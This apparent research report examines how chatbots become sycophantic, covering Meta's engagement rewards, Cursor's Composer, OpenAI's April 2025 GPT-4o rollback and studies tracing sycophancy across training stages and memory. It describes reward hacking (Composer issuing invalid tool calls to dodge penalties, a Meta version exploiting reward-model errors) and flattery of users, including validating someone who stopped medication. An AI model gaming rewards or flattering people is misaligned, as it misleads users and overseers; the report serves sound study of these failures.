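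Meta's main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging answers were. The team also trained models to predict users' behavior, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used these predictions to help choose answers for the next model to imitate.

The table shows the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The win rate is how often the reward model rated the new version's answer above the old version's. Meta calculated it separately for conversations with users and with internal testers.

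| Version | Released | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 19, 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 11, 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 30, 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 25, 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 25, 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | Jan 5, 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
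| 14 | Feb 14, 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 25, 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions increased depth, but only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically clear gains on both measures. Some of the gains did not come from how the characters talked. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, about as much as that version's whole gain.

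The characters became more cheerful. Nie and colleagues report that the share of replies with positive sentiment, as judged by another language model, rose from about 45% to 60%. The share was 47.3% in version 1 and 63.0% in version 8, the last version measured. About half of the rise came before the public launch and the rest with version 8. The large A/B tests had only just begun, so they explain little of the rise. Training on the annotators' rankings is a likelier cause. Version 8 was the most positive version measured, but it had no clear effect on engagement.

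A positive reply can be sound, and the measure doesn't separate deserved praise from undeserved praise. The team found clearer signs of approval-seeking in its data on thumbs-up. People often gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. In Meta's other experiment, people had similarly given hearts to goodbyes. They also tended to reward the answers that followed clarifying questions, but not the questions themselves. A model trained directly on thumbs-up would therefore learn to give long answers when it should first ask what the person means.

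### The failure of version 12

Version 12 got the highest reward model scores of any version so far. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, producing answers that it could not score reliably.

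The team also noticed too many emojis, which made the replies seem formulaic. It describes a surge in versions 11 and 12, but the size of the surge is uncertain because the team's figures for each version show emojis in only 16.7% of version 12's replies, a smaller share than in version 10.

To fix the problem, the team changed its instructions to annotators and the mix of training data. It also set a 65% limit on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large difference between the two win rates as a warning. It decided not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and kept them only to rank possible training examples. Version 13 came out 41 days after version 12, the longest gap in the series. Its win rate was 58.8%, and depth rose by 19.4%.

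The 65% limit is not a very convincing test for this kind of failure, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on users' conversations and still increased engagement. The difference between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others much better. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version in the table. Any threshold is still a guess, though, because there is only one failure to learn from.

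A habit can also grow without being rewarded. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating earlier messages in its training conversations. Praise could presumably persist in the same way if a developer trained a new model on conversations in which an older one had flattered people.

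Meta's test detected the problem with version 12 because the version's faults made people use the product less. If a version had increased depth by 2.9% through flattery, the same test would have counted in its favor, as OpenAI's A/B test did for the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

### Gamed rewards at Cursor

Cursor twice found that Composer was earning better rewards by avoiding work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

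A simplified reward shows why the model benefited from making broken calls. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. A broken call removes the example from training, so it in effect earns zero, which is better than −0.4. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

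In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward function until the rate stabilized.

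Both cases show the effect of a reward that lets a model avoid risk without a penalty. Cursor gave its Tab model this option deliberately. Showing nothing earns zero, because the company wants the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be wrong. In Composer, the option was accidental. Neither case involves flattery or shows that Composer was seeking approval, but a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have a similar option if candid criticism sometimes earns a thumbs-down and vague encouragement rarely does.

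Flattery would be harder to find than broken tool calls and edits, which Cursor could count. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, often after seeing whether the code works. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose gamed rewards, provided that the reward captures what users want. But a flattered user may want the praise and have no reason to complain.

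## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a company releasing an approval-seeking model to its users and then withdrawing it. OpenAI published two accounts of it by May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reconstructed the decision to release the update for the New York Times, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on the main dates but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had warned about the model.

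### What changed in training

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. To make an update, the company often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it for release.

In April, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, used fresher data, and changed how the model used memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. According to the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. There is stronger evidence that the button-based reward contributed to the problem than that memory did. OpenAI had seen memory make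 sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can together lead training to favor flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer initially scores 0.5 points less than a candid one, and that three changes each raise its relative score by 0.2. Any one change leaves the flattering answer 0.3 points behind, so training still favors candor, but all three put it 0.1 points ahead, and training begins to favor flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and a change in data or memory may affect a model in ways other than through its reward. But only a test that measured flattery in the combined model could have revealed a fault of this kind.

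Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. The teams that examined the model afterward concluded they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. This account comes from passages of their article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that the blogger ziyunli quotes. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the thumbs reward added to months of training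 on users' preferences.

### Why the model passed review

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then compared them in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

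HH also did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company must have known about the risk, since its Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy and staff had been discussing it in connection with GPT-4o. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

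The problem did show up in OpenAI's least formal check, the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model to see whether anything seems wrong. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH "off". The model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The company then had to choose between acting on this objection, which it could not quantify, and relying on its quantitative test results. It released HH and a week later called this the wrong decision.

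OpenAI described the warning in vaguer terms than the Times did. According to OpenAI, some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem internally but it never became a formal finding. The Times's version relies partly on anonymous sources, but several employees support it, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague.

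The accounts also differ on how users showed their approval. OpenAI wrote only that the people who tried the model seemed to like it, and that its A/B tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The Times's sources mention a higher rate of daily return. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the company does not optimize for time spent and cares about long-term retention, such as whether someone is still coming back after three months. That may well be the company's aim, but a higher rate of daily return in a test before release can't establish long-term retention.

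### From release to rollback

OpenAI began sending HH to users on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. At the time, the company said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday Altman had also conceded that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for flattering people) and promised a fix.

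Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of the most extreme answers. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it suggested investing $30,000 in the novelty business mentioned earlier. In one of the more worrying cases, described by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them on speaking so clearly and powerfully.

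OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was at fault, and late that night it changed the system prompt. This may have removed part of the cause, since Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.

But a new prompt could not undo the training. Joanne Jang, who headed Model Behavior, said after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt a tool for behavior such as disagreeing gracefully. On Monday, OpenAI therefore began restoring the previous version, from March, which Altman had also called sycophantic. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users had the March version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users later that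 day.

### How long each step took

The earlier figures for this update (about one day to spread, three to be recognized and two to be corrected) depend on which events mark the start and end of each period.

| Span | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread time | First users get the update, April 24 | Last users get it, April 25 | About 1 day |
| Detection lag, to Altman's first admission | April 24 | April 26 at the latest | At most 2 days |
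| Detection lag, to OpenAI's conclusion | April 24 | April 27 | About 3 days |
| Detection lag, counted from the March update | March 27 | April 27 | About 1 month |
| Correction time, to the new system prompt | April 27 | Late that night | Hours |
| Correction time, to the full rollback | April 27 | April 29 | About 2 days |
| Correction time, to a model trained against sycophancy | April 27 | August 7 | About 15 weeks |

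The spread time begins with the general release. Some users had used HH earlier, in the A/B test, but OpenAI has not published the test's dates.

The detection lag is the hardest to determine. The Model Behavior team had noticed the fault before April 24, so the company could have had a lag of zero. But the team could not stop the release alone, and the decision-makers gave more weight to the metrics than to its objections. The three days therefore measure how long public complaints took to change a decision, and are weak evidence of how long an expert takes to notice flattery.

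The lag is much longer if counted from March. On March 27, OpenAI had released an update that it described as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. Users soon complained about that one too. *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025), an Ars Technica article reposted by Creative Collaboration, dates from April 21, three days before HH came out. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, some Reddit threads on the subject had thousands of upvotes. But OpenAI did not withdraw the March version, and Altman acknowledged the problem only after HH's release, in a post on X that attributed it to "the last couple of" updates. The milder form of the habit thus went about a month without an official admission, compared with less than two days for the extreme form.

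The correction time depends on what counts as correction. The prompt reduced the problem within hours and the rollback removed HH, but neither produced a model trained to avoid flattery. Fortune (2025) quoted Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who expected that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5, released on August 7. In early live tests, GPT-5 showed roughly 70% less sycophancy than GPT-4o.

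### How conspicuous the fault had to be

HH's sycophancy was very easy to detect, but Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast that most users didn't notice it and that only a small fraction of the heaviest users flagged it. Chen took this as a sign that OpenAI had acted early. It also means that detection depended on a small group of heavy users who recognized flattery and complained in public. Some of them were deliberately testing the model; VentureBeat reports that one user pretended to have paranoid delusions to see how ChatGPT would respond.

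The A/B test had exposed ordinary users to the same model, and their reactions counted in its favor. A user who sees one flattering answer may take it as a fair opinion of their idea. The habit becomes recognizable when thousands of people compare screenshots and find that ChatGPT has called them all brilliant. Releasing the model to everyone made such comparisons easy, so in this case the fast spread probably helped people detect the habit.

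It would help less with a subtler habit. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued that GPT-4o's sycophancy drew attention because it was clumsy, and that more skillful flattery would be harder to detect. The slower response to the March version supports this, though OpenAI may also have tolerated that version because it had improved at math, science and coding.

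### What OpenAI promised and what followed

The clearest evidence of change is in OpenAI's testing. The company had promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two. One scored the model's answers to a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations, and the other measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. In Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), recorded the week GPT-5 came out, Turley said that OpenAI now tests every model release for sycophancy.

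OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This acts directly on the cause, but if the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that the grader detects while keeping some of the sycophancy that the grader misses. The live measurements reduce this worry only if they used a different grader, and the card does not give enough detail to tell.

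OpenAI has since broadened its other tests. In a 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it introduced new sets of test conversations alongside an update meant to help the model recognize distress. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, the company used a sample resembling real user traffic to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content. This tests the model under more realistic conditions, but it doesn't measure flattery.

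OpenAI only partly kept its promise to publish fuller release notes that explain known limitations even for small updates. The June 2025 notes on an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode listed occasional drops in sound quality as a known limitation. But the entries in OpenAI's model release notes for the chat model updates of February 10, March 3, March 16 and May 28, 2026, describe improvements to the model's answers and list no known limitations.

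Other promises are hard to check from outside. OpenAI said that it would treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. This is the change that would have stopped HH, but the public may never hear about a model that the company holds back. OpenAI also promised an extra trial phase for volunteers, but its model release notes do not mention one. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

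The company had also said that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. But in October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The goals in the accompanying memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

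## Which stage of training the habit comes from

User ratings probably contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025, but part of the habit may come from earlier in training. Several research groups have tested open models whose developers publish a checkpoint from each stage, and they usually find sycophancy before any preference learning. Nobody trained these models on live user ratings, however, so the findings are weak evidence of how much such ratings add to sycophancy in a commercial chatbot.

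### The usual explanation

Researchers most often attribute sycophancy to preference learning. They argue that people like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on people's judgments learns to agree. They usually cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that human raters and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. The theory of amplification described earlier starts from the same idea.

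Ethan Perez and colleagues had already found contrary evidence in 2022. Large models agreed with users' stated opinions after pre-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount this history and note that later studies have placed the origin at different stages: pre-training, fine-tuning and preference learning.

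### Scores before and after preference learning

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) test the usual explanation most directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at every major training stage in models with 3 to 8 billion weights from the SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families.

They used three tests. SycEval asks a math or medical question, argues against the model's correct answer, and counts how often the model switches to a wrong one. In the opinion test, which Perez and colleagues designed, the model is given a user's background and views and must take a side. A model with no tendency to agree would side with the user half the time. ELEPHANT uses requests for advice, including posts from people an online forum judged to be in the wrong. It measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

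| Test | Model | After pre-training | After SFT | After preference learning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
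| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's score. Preference learning raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

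Which stage the habit appears to come from depends on the test. On ELEPHANT, sycophancy scores were 27 to 35 points higher for the fine-tuned model than for the pretrained one. On SycEval, the pretrained models gave in most often, and the fine-tuned ones did somewhat better. But pretrained models produce more malformed answers, which makes their scores less reliable.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference learning on the opinion test, because a neutral score on that test is 50%. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral before preference learning and 42.0 points above it afterward, so 83% of the final excess was already present. The other two model families barely changed at this stage, and the overall conclusion still holds after this correction.

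OLMo 3's largest rise after fine-tuning came later still, when its opinion score increased by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage mainly rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, so the habit can grow during training that isn't designed around what people like.

### Looking for the habit in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which data taught the models to agree. They gave each model 450 questions from the opinion test, each with an answer that sided with the user and one that didn't. They then compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for the two kinds of answer. They used the average difference as a direction associated with agreement.

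To test this direction, they added it to the activations while the model answered 20 new prompts. At the layer where this worked best, the answers' sycophancy scores, assigned by another model, rose by about 27 points out of 100 for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but by only 7 for OLMo 3. Random directions of the same size had little effect.

They then ran samples of the training data through each model and measured how far the activations lay along the direction. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and fine-tuning data did in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on far more fine-tuning examples than preference pairs (43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 for OLMo 3 and 7 for Tülu 3). The four highest-scoring datasets in each family also came from fine-tuning.

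This evidence is weaker than the test scores. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems, including one about the cost of a father taking his three children to the pool. Solving such problems doesn't involve flattery, so the direction probably reflects a cheerful, personal style as well as agreement.

Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because preference learning trains on the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer. In all three families, preferred answers scored higher on average than rejected ones, so the preference data did favor this direction, though the tests often show little effect on behavior.

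### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that the studies disagree partly because "sycophancy" covers two behaviors. A model may defer to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or it may answer correctly and then change its answer when the user objects. They tested both on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints from five model lineages.

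For claims that come with the question, they separated the claim's influence from the model's initial confidence:

lead = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a pretrained model has a lead of 2, which makes its own answer about seven times as likely as the suggested one, a push of 3 changes its answer. If post-training raises the lead to 6, the same push no longer changes the answer, although the claim has just as much influence as before. In the experiments, post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty. A model that changes its answer less often may therefore be more confident without being any less deferential.

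The pretrained models already deferred to claims, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind in each lineage on four datasets. The pretrained and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. However, some of the apparent deference is just a response to seeing an option's letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

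When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been surest of. This tendency to give in to an objection was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference learning then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

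Yang and colleagues' pretrained models gave in to 59% to 78% of SycEval's rebuttals, but those rebuttals apply more pressure than "Are you sure?" Each rebuttal makes a case for a particular wrong answer, and some include invented evidence, while "Are you sure?" includes neither a reason nor an alternative. The two groups' results are fairly close when the pressure is similar. Both tested the pretrained Llama 3.1 model on which Tülu 3 is based. It gave in to 59% of SycEval's rebuttals, and on about half of Yao and colleagues' questions when the user's reply named a wrong answer.

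Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the raters' judgments instead of the training stages. They found that raters preferred validating answers only slightly, and often where validation was appropriate. Training on those judgments should therefore add little sycophancy, which fits what Yang and colleagues observed. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on the judgments.

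All three papers count against the idea that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy in every model, but they offer no single alternative. Yang and colleagues emphasize pre-training and fine-tuning, Yao and colleagues trace each behavior to its own origin, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that personalization, which happens after training, has the largest effect.

### When preference learning does add a lot

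In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference learning had a much larger effect. They challenged models on 1,000 factual questions that every model had answered correctly. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization. Direct preference optimization had added only 3.3 points on SycEval, perhaps because the fine-tuned model already gave in to SycEval's stronger rebuttals 60.5% of the time.

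The habit came from the models used to generate OLMo 3's training data, not from human approval. For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers had taken the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives better answers, but it also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training OLMo 3 to resemble the large model and differ from the small one passed on this habit too. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when the researchers trained it on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

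A person reading the data would not have noticed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the model did not agree sycophantically in any of them. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible hardly helped, because the effect came from small differences spread across the whole dataset.

Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a wider pool of models, and preference learning slightly reduced the model's sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, Tülu 3's sycophancy more than doubled. So preference learning can add the habit quickly, but whether it does depends on the answers being compared.

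### What models inherit and what they don't

Models built on the same pretrained model share some of its tendencies. Huang and Cai measured how much more often a model abandoned its verdict on a moral question after hearing an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. This difference usually changed only modestly between the pretrained and released versions, with a median change of 11 percentage points up or down.

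Yielding appears at different stages depending on the training data. In OLMo 3, it rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps when the developers added examples of instructions and answers near the end of pre-training. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

Post-training mostly determines which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tested two assistants built on the same pretrained Llama model with a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the assistants were given an opposing opinion, the probability of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own assistant. An auditor therefore can't assume that two assistants built on the same pretrained model will fail on the same questions.

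The internal basis for sycophancy also seems to form very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction for sycophancy in the model's activations within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pre-training. Adding that direction to the finished assistant still made it more sycophantic. This shows that the model could represent sycophancy early on, but not that it already behaved that way.

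Studies disagree on whether pretrained models have the habit. For *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading hints into multiple-choice questions. Four of five pretrained models followed the hints no more than 4% as often as their post-trained counterparts. Yao and colleagues found far more deference with similar prompts, and the two results are hard to reconcile fully.

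The exception in Gupta and colleagues' experiment was Qwen2.5, which followed hints more often before post-training than after. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it. Those chat models may have passed on their own habits, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

### Why these results don't clear user ratings

The developers of these open models built their preference data largely from other models' answers, and often had a model choose between them. The results show that a model can become sycophantic without learning from users' ratings, and that preference learning often adds little sycophancy. They don't show what happens when a company gives heavy weight to ratings from millions of users. Meta's experiment with hearts and OpenAI's April 2025 update are better evidence of that, and in both cases the model changed noticeably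 after a single update.

Fine-tuning and preference learning are also not fully separate here, because much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial chat models that had already been through preference learning. One model's raters' preference for agreeable answers could therefore reach another model through the example answers it was trained on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not examine it, because the companies keep their training methods secret.

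The three model families also share training data. SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 both use fine-tuning data made for Tülu 3, and SmolLM3 also uses Tülu 3's preference prompts. A fault in that data could appear in all three families, so the nine comparisons are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be.

### A slow layer and a fast layer

These findings suggest that a chatbot's approval-seeking habit has a slow layer, from pre-training text and fine-tuning examples that developers reuse from one model to the next, and a fast layer, from recent changes such as updates based on user ratings or A/B tests, or a new system prompt. In the earlier worked example, the slow layer would account for the 5% of answers that flattered at the start, and the fast layer would account for the rise to 95.5% over twelve rounds.

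The two layers build up at different speeds. The Tülu 3 data dates from 2024 and was still shaping new models in 2025. Reused data like this can spread a habit for years through models from different organizations, without anyone deciding to train for it. An update based on ratings can add a habit within days or weeks, but only to the company's own model.

An approval-seeking habit can also move from the fast stage of training to the slow one. If a company trains a chatbot on ratings and other developers then train their models on its answers, those models may pick up the habit. If the first company later stopped training on ratings or rolled back its model, the other models would still have the habit and the shared data would still contain the chatbot's answers.

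Nobody has measured how much each stage of training contributes to the habit in a commercial chatbot. That would require testing checkpoints from every stage, with and without the user ratings, and companies don't publish those checkpoints.

### Pleasing one user more without retraining

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic toward one person while its weights stay the same. Many chatbots store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so the model's input includes a description of that person's views and preferences.

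Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models using invented users. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The profile's effect shrank to 3.9 points when a long conversation about science, math and coding separated it from the question.

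*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Agreement increased most when the models had stored memory profiles, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some AI agents decide what to save to memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user insisted that throwing away belongings is never correct and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent told the client to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

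Across 16 models, agents relied on the user's claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they had not. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of saving, since an agent is probably more likely to save a claim it already accepts. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs without a saved note, which suggests the notes do matter. In 38.8% of runs, the agent also recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

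Newer models do much better. Depending on the agent software, the failure rate was 13% to 15% for GPT-6 Sol and 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5.

A habit that forms through memory needs only one conversation to form, which is faster than any retraining. But it has to form again for each user, much as a habit in a profession forms separately in each practitioner. A company that tests its model without stored notes won't see it. Correcting the agent in conversation is less effective than editing the stored note, and even editing reduced failures only from 36.3% to 30.3% with one agent program and from 37.9% to 31.6% with the other.

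## How a habit spreads through a profession

A profession takes up an approval-seeking habit one practitioner at a time. Doctors may copy colleagues or respond to outsiders such as patients and drug companies. Newcomers may arrive with habits that older doctors lack, and a doctor who changes jobs may adjust to the new workplace. Nobody has measured how fast a habit of pleasing patients spreads through a whole profession. Researchers have measured each of these processes for drugs, procedures or spending, and found times ranging from a few months to more than a decade.

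### Imitation and outside influence

Researchers often describe the spread of something new with the Bass model, which comes from marketing. In this model, people who have not yet adopted a product do so at a rate of

p + q × F(t)

where F(t) is the share of people who have adopted it by time t. The coefficient p stands for outside influence, such as advertising, which acts on people whether or not anyone else has adopted. The coefficient q stands for imitation, which grows stronger as the number of adopters rises. If nobody has adopted at the start, the share at time t is

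F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p+q)t))

Marketing researchers often quote p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year as typical values for consumer products. At first there is nobody to imitate, so people adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Once half have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year, mostly from imitation.

| | p | q | Years until half adopt | Years until 95% adopt |
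|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Outside influence doubled | 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Imitation doubled | 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| No imitation | 0.03 | 0 | 23.1 | 99.9 |

With the typical values, the share rises from 10% to 90% in about nine and a half years. In the earlier example of a chatbot retrained on ratings, the same rise in flattery took about nine rounds. The two curves have nearly the same shape because, once a habit is under way, each process adds a roughly constant amount to its log-odds, 0.41 a year in the Bass model and 0.5 a round in the chatbot. Both numbers are only illustrative. A round of training can take a day or two, so the habit spreads faster in the chatbot mainly because a round is much shorter than a year.

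Dunn, Braithwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Nation-scale adoption of new medicines by doctors*, fitted the Bass model to 103 commonly prescribed drugs that entered use in Australia from 1992 onward. For each drug, they estimated the time from the first recorded prescription until monthly prescriptions reached 95% of their maximum. The median was 8.2 years, and the middle half took between 4.9 and 12.1 years.

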